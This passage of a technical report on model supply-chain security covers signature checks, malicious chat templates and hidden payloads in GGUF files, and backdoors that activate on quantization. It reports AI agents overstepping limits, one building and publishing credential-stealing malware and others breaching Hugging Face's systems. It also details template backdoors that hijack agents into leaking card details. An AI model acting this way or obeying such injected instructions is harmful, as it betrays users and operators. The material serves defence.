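| Weights | only the encrypted connection to the hub | the model's publisher, the hub, or someone who has taken over either one's account |
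| Tokenizer, settings and chat template | only the encrypted connection to the hub | the same people, who could change one small file and leave the weights alone |
| Copy of the model that the insurer keeps on a shared disk for later starts | nothing | any workload that can write to the disk |

This arrangement can also make pods with identical settings behave differently. Suppose the insurer starts ten copies of the pod on Monday and five more on Thursday. If the publisher changes the chat template on Wednesday, only the five newer pods will use the changed version. All fifteen have the same image digest and pass the same signature check, so an engineer who compared their images would find no difference.

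The simplest improvement is to specify the model's commit identifier instead of accepting the latest version. All the pods would then load the same files, but the insurer still wouldn't have checked who published them.

To check the model's publisher with the Model Validation Operator, the insurer would first run a separate job to download the model and its signature to a shared volume. The pod would mount that volume, and the operator's init container would verify the files before the serving program started. The engineer would also have to change the program's settings to load the model from the volume. If the settings still used the old hub name, the program would download another copy of the model, which the operator would not have verified.

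Alternatively, the insurer could package the model, sign it and mount it as an image volume:

```yaml
volumes:
  - name: claims-model
    image:
      reference: registry.insurer.example/claims-model@sha256:b80e53a7...
```

Kyverno could verify the signatures on both the program and the model before admitting the pod. The machine would also hash the model's layers as it downloaded them. Blocking the pod's connections to outside hubs would stop the serving program from fetching other files after it started.

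### Changes after the check

With the shared volume, the operator verifies the files some time before the serving program reads them. Sigstore writes that the operator ensures that only verified models ever run, but this is true only if nobody changes the files between the check and the read. Mounting the volume as read-only in the serving pod doesn't prevent such changes if another pod can write to it. The insurer should therefore let only the download job write to the volume, and remove that permission once the job has finished.

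Tags create a similar gap for packaged models. Suppose the pod's settings refer to the model as "claims-model:v1". The admission tool looks up v1 in the registry, receives a digest and verifies its signature. The machine looks up the tag again when it downloads the model a few seconds later, and a compromised registry could return a different digest. The machine may also skip the download and use an older copy already stored under the same tag. In either case, the pod would run a different version from the one the admission tool checked.

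Giving the digest in the pod's settings, as in the example above, avoids both problems. Qi and colleagues' sample settings instead request the serving image by the tag "latest" and the model by the tag "v1", and have the machine reuse a stored copy of the model if it has one. The settings are meant as a demonstration, but readers who copy them into production would have these problems even with a signature policy in place. Harbor, the registry that Qi and colleagues use, can prevent people from moving tags, which helps as long as nobody has taken over Harbor itself.

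Large clusters have more places where a file could change. Qi and colleagues distribute models with Dragonfly, a tool that lets machines copy pieces of a model from one another so that hundreds of them don't all download from the registry at once. They also copy models to some machines in advance. A signed manifest makes this sharing safer because a machine can compare each layer with its digest and reject altered data, whichever machine sent it.

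Admission control also runs only when a pod starts. If the supplier discovers a stolen key on Tuesday and has the key's certificate revoked, a pod that started on Monday keeps running. Somebody has to find and restart the affected pods, and the image digests in their settings make them easier to find.

### A signed model with the wrong licence

In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) tested whether a cluster could reject a model for a reason unrelated to tampering. He built a Kubernetes cluster with no outside network connection and brought in the images, signatures and admission rules as a single signed file. The models were OCI artifacts that pods mounted as image volumes.

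His Kyverno policy imposed four conditions on a model:

- It had to come from the cluster's own registry, and the pod had to request it by digest.
- The cluster's operator had to have signed it.
- It had to have an AI-BOM, also signed by the operator.
- The AI-BOM had to give the model's licence as Apache 2.0 or MIT, the two that the site allowed.

Kyverno refused a model that the operator had validly signed, because the model's AI-BOM listed version 3 of the GPL, which sets terms for sharing modified versions. A policy that checked only the first two conditions would have admitted it. Mikhalev gives the example of a model whose licence changes between releases. An operator could easily sign the new release without noticing the change.

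He runs the test every day with seven pods, one that meets all the conditions and six that each break a rule. In the results from 18 October 2026, Kyverno admitted the correct pod. It refused an unsigned model, a model signed by a stranger and a model without an AI-BOM, and gave the matching reason each time. Testing the reasons is sensible because a faulty policy might refuse every pod, which would look like success if the test contained only bad models.

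Mikhalev's cluster is a small working example of CoSAI's third maturity level, in which software makes decisions based on signed records. Kyverno can't check whether the operator entered the correct licence. The published rule is also slightly loose, because it accepts an AI-BOM if any listed model has a permitted licence. An AI-BOM listing an Apache-licensed base model and a GPL-licensed derivative would pass.

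Companies that applied the same rule to models from public hubs would probably refuse many of them, because about a quarter of the AI-BOMs that Erfan and colleagues generated listed no licence. They would have to research the missing licences by hand or make exceptions.

### How many organisations enforce signatures

No published survey appears to count the organisations that block unsigned models. Ayushi and Sharma, engineers at Red Hat, write that people sign and verify container images but "almost never" do the same for models, though they give no figures. Their claim about models fits the code that Nguyen and colleagues studied.

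Their description of images is probably too generous, given how few people used Docker Content Trust or checked the provenance of Kubernetes' images.

Counting installations of Ratify or Kyverno wouldn't show how many companies block unsigned models. Many companies use Kyverno for rules that have nothing to do with signatures, and others only log failed checks. Even a cluster that blocks every unsigned image may allow its pods to download models from a hub. A useful survey would have to ask companies what happens when someone tries to start a pod with an unsigned model.

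## Malicious model repositories in 2026 and the files signatures leave out

A model downloaded from a hub comes with small files in addition to its weights. During 2026, both researchers and attackers used such files to make models harmful without changing the weights.

### Templates, configuration and unused space

Most chat templates are short programs written in Jinja2. They run each time a user sends a message and mark where each speaker's turn begins. They can also test for a condition and insert text that never appears in the chat window. Hodgkinson points out in *Trust at Inference Time* that such additions can steer a model even if its weights are clean. If a stranger edited the template of the insurer's model, the chatbot could answer most customers correctly but mislead anyone who mentioned a broken windscreen.

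JFrog's *gguf ssti* describes a flaw that let a template run code on the user's computer. The flaw affected only one library, llama-cpp-python, in versions before 0.2.72. Fixing it doesn't stop a template from adding instructions, because templates are meant to add text.

A model's configuration file can name Python files in the repository for loading the model. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs them only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. The publisher's code then runs before the program reads any weights.

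The third hiding place is specific to GGUF, the single-file format in which people usually share quantized models. A GGUF file's header gives the position of each tensor, and programs read only those positions. If the last tensor ends at byte 5,000,000,000 and the file has 5,011,470,000 bytes, the model doesn't use the remaining 11.47 MB. An attacker can store a program there, but it does nothing until someone extracts and runs it. According to Düzgün, safetensors files don't allow this, because the loader rejects a file unless its tensors fill it exactly.

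GGUF keeps the chat template in the same file as the weights, so a signature on the file covers both, along with any bytes that no program reads. Models in other formats usually have separate template and configuration files, which a publisher can leave unsigned.

### Measuring what an altered template can do

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested how far an attacker could control a model by editing only its template. Their attacker downloads a GGUF model, adds fewer than ten lines to the template and uploads the result to a public hub. If T is the original template and m the conversation, the altered template T′ produces

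T′(m) = π + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger, and T(m) otherwise,

where π is a hidden instruction. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before.

Fogel and colleagues ran 18 models from seven families with the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. In one test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model answered medicine instead of the priesthood. In other tests, the instruction was to include a web address the attacker had chosen.

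| Effect, averaged over the models | Original template, no trigger | Altered template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | 90% | 15% |
| Attacker's address visible in the answer | 0% | 90% |
| Address hidden in a comment | 0% | 81% |
| Address in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

Using only the trigger or only the altered template changed factual accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on average, but by 6 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Fogel and colleagues summarise the success rate for web addresses as above 80%, which holds for the first two forms but not the encoded one. They repeated the tests on three models in four programs for running models (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and the success rates differed by less than 5% on average. All four programs run the template before the model receives any text, so switching programs gives no protection.

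The same method worked on AI agents. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent mock card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the altered template hijacked GPT-OSS 20B in 69% of triggered runs, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model in 61%, and Qwen3 8B in 19%. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to its long reasoning and say the low rate is not a safety property. But in some failed attacks, Qwen reasoned only about the user's task, which looks at least partly like resistance.

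Defences against malicious instructions in users' messages or retrieved documents did little to stop the attack, because the template puts its instruction where the operator's instructions normally go. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against the Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary task.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, then removed them. The hub's scanners, which look for known malware, unsafe pickle files and similar threats, raised no warning. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally. Neither company committed to a fix.

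### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

By November 2026, attackers were using altered templates outside the laboratory. On 26 November, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security project Malspark and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, people had downloaded the five models 2,428 times.

An account called Mir2k published two of the models, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. The unused space after the last tensor in each file held a Windows program that could steal passwords, watch the user through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mir2k uploaded the models with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates twice on 26 November. The new templates made the model begin every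 answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program if the user ran it.

The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model that it advertised to people working in security. When a common phrase appeared, their template inserted a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the agent had permission to run commands and the model followed the instruction. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

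Loading any of the five models was harmless in itself. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers reached. Düzgün cites more than 2,400 victims in his headline but explains in the text that the hub counts downloads, not people. Faisal reports that a later check found 2,807 downloads, so the earlier figure isn't an upper limit either. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November has the hidden program but not the template that prints the command.

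Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but on 29 November KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a copy of one timdedid model still available in Ollama's model library, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it, by comparing the digest in Ollama's manifest with the one in Düzgün's report. Companies can search their own storage for the published digests in the same way, and will find the files even if someone has renamed them.

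Because the template changed late, a single review would not have been enough. If the insurer had inspected a Mir2k template on 25 November but let its servers fetch the latest version at each start, it would have approved a harmless template and loaded a malicious one a day later. Pinning the servers to the reviewed commit would have kept the harmless template, but the hidden program would still have been in the file.

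### What the scan could have missed

Düzgün's scanner looks for suspicious logic in templates and for data in unused parts of GGUF files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scanner read 572,184 templates without running them. This makes the scan safe and fast, but an attacker who expects it can disguise the logic. Fogel and colleagues describe how a template could encode the trigger or split the condition across several parts and still behave the same way.

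According to Faisal, 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. Reading all of that in a day would have required about 30 gigabytes per second, so Düzgün's scan almost certainly read only selected parts of each file. It would have missed a backdoor trained into the weights.

The survey also covered only one day, and it could not include private repositories or anything the hub had already taken down. On 25 November, a scan of templates alone would have missed both Mir2k models, though a check for unused space could have caught them. Five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories is about one in 45,000, and that rate is best read as a minimum.

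### An AI agent that published malware

One group of repositories disappeared two days before the scan. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog found that a new account had uploaded a fake fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on 24 November. The model's configuration file named Python files that stole passwords and access keys from the machine loading it. The attacker had also put the malicious code in two pickle files and tried to run code through the chat template, but up-to-date versions of PyTorch and Transformers block both.

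Fourteen seconds after the model was uploaded, its code ran on the machine that had created it and published that machine's secrets on Hugging Face. JFrog concluded from those secrets, with high confidence, that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

Five hours later, the same account, under another name, published a second model. It contained no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign that the code had stolen anything from a real victim.

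The code sent what it stole to a repository on Hugging Face, so a company that watched only for connections to unfamiliar sites might have missed the theft. ThreatRoundup advises companies to let their model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. It also advises users to read a model's Python files before running them, and to request a specific version.

### Signing only some of the files

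*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, from August 2026, examines an attack split between two files that a signature on the weights wouldn't cover. The first is a wrapper, a program that prepares the model's input and formats its answers. The second is a settings file. The researchers altered the wrapper so that it changes the model's answer only if

[HMAC(k, marker) = a] and [SHA-256(W) = h].

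HMAC is a digest computed with a secret key, k. The marker is text hidden in the wrapper, and W is the wrapper's own text with comments and extra spaces removed. The settings file contains the expected values a and h, so a reviewer who opens it sees only two digests. Removing the marker or editing the wrapper's logic disables the attack.

The researchers tried this with 15 language and vision models. The two conditions worked as designed every time. In five recent models, the change, usually a harmless banner, appeared in 91% to 100% of answers. The wrapper edits the answer after the model has finished, so testing many models adds little to the evidence, and the method also worked with closed models such as GPT-5.4 mini.

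The paper then tests several defences on the five models. Scanning the settings or the wrapper, filtering the text, and signing only some files each left the attack working in 68% to 82% of cases. With Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75% with partial signing, although a signature on other files shouldn't affect an unsigned wrapper. The paper attributes such losses to formatting and filtering, which doesn't explain why signing would cause them.

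The researchers reasoned that signing and verifying the whole release would block the attack, but they did not test this. Their reasoning is sound if the signature belongs to the original developer. However, an attacker who publishes the altered release can also sign all of it, and the user would then have to notice that the signer is not the original developer.

The attack also has a practical weakness. To activate it, an attacker has to supply the secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper, and the paper doesn't explain how an outsider would get the key there. Mir2k's attack was simpler and needed no such access.

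For wrappers that change after release, the researchers propose a filter that compares the running wrapper with a trusted digest and logs which version produced each answer. This could catch changes made after a signature check at startup. The filter needs a source for the trusted digest, such as a signed manifest, and it will accept a malicious wrapper if the digest matches that wrapper.

### Three reasons a signature might not help

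A missing signature is only one possible reason these attacks succeeded. The publisher may have been malicious and able to produce a valid signature, or the user may not have had a specific publisher to check for.

| Case | Was the altered file unsigned? | Could the attacker have signed it validly? | Was there an expected publisher to check for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel and colleagues' altered templates | Yes | Yes, under the attacker's own name | Partly: the model has a known developer, but developers usually leave GGUF versions to volunteers |
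| Mir2k's two models | Probably; no report mentions a signature | Yes, including again after each change of template | No |
| timdedid's three models | Probably; no report mentions a signature | Yes | No |
| The AI agent's repositories | Probably; no report mentions a signature | Yes | No: the name suggested a tuned Llama, but anyone may publish one |
| *Conjunctive Poisoning* | Yes, in the partial-signing test | Yes, but not as the original developer | Yes: the victim believes the release is official |

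Signing every file would have decided the outcome only in the last case, and perhaps in the first if the developer had published a signed GGUF file. In the three real cases, the attackers owned the accounts and could have signed whatever they uploaded.

A company could have refused all of these models by accepting only models signed by someone on an approved list. That rule would also have excluded honest volunteers, whose work many people want because the original developer offers nothing similar. All five models in Düzgün's report were advertised as uncensored or abliterated. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the hub had more than 6,500 such models in July. Users can't look for the original developer's signature on these models because the developer didn't make them.

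KIberblick suggests asking who is behind an account, how long it has been active and whether anyone can trace how the file was made. The Mir2k account would have done badly on all three. It was new and had 12 empty repositories named after models people expected soon. Signatures could help by letting users confirm that a new file comes from the same volunteer whose earlier files were sound.

Signatures are more useful when the hub may have been compromised. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence that anyone had altered public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) and eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Users who had a publisher's signature and knew who should have signed could check the files for changes themselves,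 while everyone else had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

### What scanning adds

A scanner can find a malicious template no matter who signed it, even when the publisher is the attacker. However, ThreatRoundup reports that general-purpose tools such as antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live Mir2k models. KIberblick points out that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, its malware scan covers only files under 2 GB. Many model files are larger.

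Düzgün's gguf-radar, one of the newer tools, checks the template and the unused space for hidden data. It can rebuild the file without that data and leave the weights unchanged, but the company then has to sign the clean copy itself. KIberblick hadn't tested the tool, which was only days old, and advised people to read its code and run it in isolation.

Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing a model's template with the one its original developer published, since added lines show up clearly. But many companies change templates for good reasons, such as adding safety rules, and the comparison would flag those changes too. A scanner on PyPI instead compares the results of running both templates on ten fixed conversations. It warns the user if it can't find the original, which could happen often with models from obscure accounts. It would also miss a trigger that appears in none of the ten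 conversations. *c4nary*, also on PyPI, avoids this problem by reading the template's logic without running it, though a disguised condition might get past it.

Because people often reuse templates, model hubs could realistically review every distinct one. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct templates. Reviewers could record the digests of the harmless ones and then inspect only new templates. The hub would still need a way to handle the many small variations that people upload.

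A company can also avoid the downloaded template by supplying a separate template file, which programs such as llama.cpp allow and ThreatRoundup recommends for teams. The insurer could review one template, sign it together with the weights, and configure its servers to use it instead of the template inside the GGUF file. A later change on the hub would then not affect its chatbot, but the insurer would still rely on whoever produced the weights.

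## Quantized models: why the signed weights are often not the weights people run

The insurer's chatbot runs on a 4-bit copy of the claims model. A laboratory that signs a model usually signs its full-precision weights, which use 16 bits each. Converting them to 4 bits replaces nearly all of the bytes the signature covered, so anyone checking whether the copy is faithful has to examine the conversion.

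### How block quantization works

Most people who run models on their own computers use GGUF files made with llama.cpp, an open-source program that both converts models and runs them. In its usual 4-bit format, llama.cpp divides the weights into blocks of 32. It stores a scale and a minimum for each block, and a code from 0 to 15 for each weight. When the model runs, the program recovers an approximate weight from these:

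weight ≈ code × scale + minimum.

Suppose a block has a scale of 0.04 and a minimum of −0.30. The 16 codes then stand for −0.30, −0.26 and so on up to 0.30. A weight of 0.113 gets code 10, which the program reads back as 0.10. Every other weight between 0.08 and 0.12 gets the same code.

llama.cpp doesn't read the scale directly off the weights. As Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, explain, it tries several slightly different scales and keeps the one that best reproduces the block, typically by minimising an error such as

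L = Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − (qᵢ × scale + minimum))²,

where xᵢ is an original weight, qᵢ its code and wᵢ its importance. The person doing the conversion can run the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most. llama.cpp saves these measurements in a calibration file called an importance matrix, or imatrix.

The converter also chooses a preset, such as Q4_K_M, which stores most tensors at 4 bits and some at higher precision. Qwen, a Chinese lab that makes a widely used family of open models, says a good mixture greatly reduces the error while only slightly increasing the size. In *qwen2.5 7b instruct quantized*, bigavlog's Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B averages 4.91 bits per weight and takes up about 4.7 GB, compared with about 15 GB at 16 bits.

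### Who makes the files

The original developer often leaves quantization to others. LM Studio's *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct GGUF* credits Qwen with the model and a volunteer called bartowski with the quantization, while LM Studio hosts the file. IBM is one exception, as its *gguf* repository contains an automated pipeline that converts and quantizes the company's Granite models.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that other people repackaged each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times in compressed formats. They made about 1,800 such copies of one account's 192 models, and those copies would remain available if the hub removed the originals. A laboratory that withdraws a faulty model likewise has difficulty reaching everyone who runs a quantized version.

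If the volunteer who made the insurer's 4-bit file signs it, the signature proves only who released it, because someone who altered the weights during conversion could also sign the result. To check the conversion without trusting the volunteer, somebody has to repeat it from the original signed weights and compare the results.

Software developers call this approach reproducible builds. If two people compile the same source code separately and get identical bytes, neither has to trust the other's computer. Liu and Tsai note that more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux system, now pass automated tests of this kind. Developers achieved this partly by removing details that vary for no good reason, such as the time of the build.

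### A census of 198 repositories

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and asked how many contained a file that an outsider could rebuild exactly. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. The researchers chose one file from each, preferably the Q4_K_M version, and read only its header. They checked for four things:

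- the full-precision weights that went into the conversion
- the version of the quantization program
- the calibration file, if the publisher had used one
- the build environment, meaning details such as the compiler and the type of processor

None of the 198 repositories had all four. For 148 of them, an outsider could obtain the source weights and any calibration file, and lacked only a record of the program and its environment. The 148 include repositories that only name a base model with public weights, and for a fine-tuned model those may be the wrong weights. The number falls to 111 if the repository itself must include a full-precision GGUF file.

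The zero partly reflects the GGUF format, which has no standard field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its header alone. Publishers can still describe the environment on the model's web page, or card. The researchers searched all 198 cards and found that 19 gave the llama.cpp release and none gave the compiler, processor or relevant arithmetic setting. The census therefore measures what publishers disclose and doesn't show that the files are impossible to rebuild. For 44 of the files, which used other formats, the researchers hadn't established that the environment affects the result.

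### Trying to rebuild the files

Liu and Tsai next tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories, all by bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and three sizes of Qwen3.5, each in Q4_K_M and in the simpler 8-bit format Q8_0. Liu and Tsai used the llama.cpp release named on the card, bartowski's full-precision weights and calibration file, and the standard preset. They reproduced none of the four Q4_K_M files and only one of the four Q8_0 files.

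Part of the problem was the recipe, the list of which tensors get which precision. For the Qwen3.5 models, bartowski kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard preset does, but the card gave only the preset's name, "Q4_K_M". The researchers could copy the recipe from the file's header, which lists the precision of every tensor. When they tested all 23 quantized versions of the smallest Qwen3.5 model, they reproduced every one with the recipe and none with the preset's name alone.

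Copying the recipe from the file under test slightly limits the check, because the rebuild can show that the volunteer followed the recipe but not that the recipe was sensible.

### One rounding or two

The other missing detail was a compiler setting that affects rounding. NVIDIA's guide to floating-point arithmetic gives a decimal example in which a computer keeps five significant digits and calculates x² − 1 for x = 1.0008. The exact square is 1.00160064. A computer that rounds after multiplying gets 1.0016, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.0016000. Many processors can instead multiply and add in one operation, rounding only at the end. That gives 0.0016006, which is closer to the exact answer. The arithmetic standard allows both methods.

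When a compiler merges a multiplication and an addition in this way, programmers call it floating-point contraction. In recent releases of llama.cpp, the quantization code is contracted by default on ARM processors, such as Apple's, but not on x86 processors from Intel and AMD. A difference in the last digit rarely matters except when llama.cpp compares two candidate scales that fit a block almost equally well. Two computers may then choose different scales, which can give many weights in the block different codes.

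In Liu and Tsai's tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary ARM and x86 builds produced different files for three of four formats. Only Q8_0, which involves no search for a scale, matched. All four formats matched when the researchers compiled the program with -ffp-contract=off, which tells the compiler not to merge floating-point operations.

They also measured the flag's effect on quality. The Q4_K_M model's perplexity rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is within measurement error. They tested only one model and format. A developer proposed in July 2026 that llama.cpp adopt the setting for its quantization code, but the maintainers had not merged the change by September.

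The table shows how many tensors matched in the eight rebuilt files. On x86 the default build already avoids contraction, so only the recipe was missing.

| File | Tensors in file | x86, card only | x86, with recipe | ARM, with recipe | ARM, with recipe and flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | **335** | 193 | **335** |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | **335** | 193 | **335** |
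| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | **441** | 252 | **441** |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | **335** | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | **335** | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | **441** | **441** | **441** |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | **339** | **339** | **339** | **339** |

With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched completely on x86 and five did on ARM. Two others nearly matched on ARM, differing only in blocks of zeros, which the two kinds of processor store as different codes that both decode to zero.

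The researchers never got a match for the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B. Bartowski had made it with an older llama.cpp release that was compiled by default for the exact processor of the build machine, and the researchers couldn't identify that machine. *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* (bmwiedemann, 2025) turns off this default when someone asks for a reproducible build, but it doesn't help with files already made on unknown machines.

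A further test suggests the method also works for models other than Qwen. The researchers rebuilt two of bartowski's quantized versions of an IBM Granite model, and both rebuilds matched bartowski's files once the researchers had the recipe. For one small Qwen model, they also repeated the step before quantization. They converted Qwen's published weights to a 16-bit GGUF file and got an exact copy of bartowski's, so an outsider could trace that file back to the developer's own weights.

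These comparisons covered only the tensors. llama.cpp writes the calibration file's path on the converter's disk into the header, so the complete files would have differed anyway. But the header also holds the chat template, so checking a rebuild by its tensors alone would miss an altered template. It would also miss a program hidden after the last tensor, as in the two Mir2k models.

### Calibration data that doesn't repeat

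Liu and Tsai had used bartowski's own calibration file. They also tried to recreate the file for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, using the sample text linked from its card, the same weights and the stated llama.cpp release. The new file had the right structure and token counts, but none of its 186 sets of importance values exactly matched the original.

The values typically differed by about 0.005%. Calibration adds up very many results, and processors can add them in different orders and round at different points. The researchers got different values on ARM and x86, and switching off contraction didn't help. Neither machine reproduced bartowski's values, so he presumably used other hardware or another software path, perhaps a graphics processor.

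These differences were tiny, but using the recreated file for quantization changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to release the calibration file itself, not just a link to the sample text. A rebuild will then show whether the publisher used that file, but not whether its values were computed honestly. A malicious publisher could choose importance values that make particular weights less accurate, and an exact rebuild would reproduce the damage.

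### Accepting small differences

Since honest rebuilds can differ slightly, a verifier might accept any file that is close enough. Sharif's draft standard, for example, records an error tolerance for each layer of a quantized model. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering could go undetected under such a rule.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching contraction on or off changed 0.22% of the weights, and half of those moved by less than 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a weight's code by one step typically moved it about 20 times as far. A verifier can therefore find careless tampering by counting the larger movements. But different computers produce different amounts of legitimate variation, and a verifier who doesn't know which computer made the file has to allow for all of them. Under the most permissive rule tested, an attacker could change the codes of just under 0.2% of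 the 4-bit weights, about 2 million, without being detected.

An attacker who chooses the weights carefully needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai made small edits to the weights that represent a single word, keeping each edit below the verifier's threshold, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A similar edit changed the model's answer to a factual question, though a third attempt failed. None of the statistical tests detected the edits, so they recommend exact rebuilds and treat their statistics only as a measure of the danger.

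### Checking a random sample

Rebuilding a whole model takes a large download and some computing time, so a verifier might prefer to rebuild a random sample of its blocks. If an attacker has altered m of a model's N blocks, the chance that k random checks find at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − m/N)^k.

Suppose an attacker has altered 1,000 of 1,000,000 blocks. Each check has a 0.1% chance of landing on an altered block. The chance that 3,000 checks all miss is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of detecting the attack.

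The formula assumes the verifier can pick the same block twice. This makes little difference for 3,000 checks but matters for larger samples, so the table assumes the verifier never repeats a block.

| Altered blocks in 1,000,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Sampling works worst against careful attackers who change very few weights. The edit that changed the model's answer for the opposite of "hot" touched only the weights for one word, which fill a handful of blocks. A verifier would have to rebuild much of the model to be reasonably sure of finding it.

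The saving is also smaller than it appears. To rebuild a block, the verifier needs the matching part of the source weights and proof that the signature covers it. If the laboratory signed a single digest of the whole file, the verifier has to download the whole file to check any part of it. Splitting the file into 1 GB shards, as the OMS tool can, wouldn't help much, because 3,000 random checks would almost certainly include blocks from every shard. Sampling also requires honest rebuilds to match exactly, since otherwise a mismatch could be a rounding difference.

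### Source weights that turn harmful when quantized

Rebuilding a quantized model exactly from its source weights does not rule out an attack, because the source weights themselves may be malicious. Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. The attack works even if the person who quantizes the weights is honest.

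The attack works because quantization rounds different weights to the same value. In the earlier example, every weight between 0.08 and 0.12 became 0.10. An attacker can first train a harmful model, then adjust its weights within such ranges until the full-precision model behaves well. Quantization removes these adjustments, so the quantized model is harmful again.

Earlier researchers had done this with simple formats, in which an attacker can calculate the ranges exactly. In formats like Q4_K_M, the scale depends on all the weights in the block, so changing one weight can shift the range of another. Some people might have hoped that this complexity would prevent the attack. Egashira and colleagues got around it by estimating narrower ranges that usually hold. They tested three models, and these are the results for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, in Q4_K_M:

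| Test | Original model, full precision | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention a chosen brand | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the altered model wrote safer code than the original, which could attract users. General benchmarks also did little to reveal the problem. The code-writing model scored 65.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at full precision and 64.6% after quantization. The researchers could also prepare one model to turn harmful in any of nine GGUF formats, though the effect was weaker in some.

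If the company that fine-tuned the claims model had prepared it this way, every check in this section would pass. The company's signature would be valid, the volunteer's conversion would be faithful, and an independent rebuild would produce exactly the same harmful file. Liu and Tsai accept that their method can't detect this attack. They tried the published attack code on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and didn't get it to work, but that model was smaller than any Egashira and colleagues used.

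The most direct defence is to test the quantized file. The attack in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) depends on a company testing a model at full precision and quantizing it afterwards. The paper also notes that an outside attacker who publishes on a public hub doesn't know which format a company will choose and can only target common ones. This offers limited protection because so many people use Q4_K_M. Testing the quantized file can still miss the harm, because *AGENTQ* (2026) extends the attack to agents that misbehave only when a trigger appears.

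Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization restored the original level of code security. The right amount varied between models. A Qwen model worked well with ten times as much noise as Llama needed, but that amount began to make Llama noticeably worse. Noise also interferes with exact rebuilds unless the publisher records how to generate the same noise. Other researchers are working on repairs. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes a way to remove the harmful behaviour from the weights.

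A company that tests its quantized model also has to test any adapter it adds later. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments Only Requires a Disguised Adapter* (2026), the attacker supplies only a LoRA adapter, doesn't change the base model and doesn't need to know how the victim will quantize it.

### A signed record of the conversion

To make rebuilding routine, Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a record of everything that went into the conversion. They suggest basing it on in-toto statements, and note that SLSA provenance already has general fields that could hold the details. For the insurer's model, the record might look like this, with invented digests and plain words in place of identifiers:

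```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "claims-model-Q4_K_M.gguf", "digest": { "sha256": "d2057be1..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
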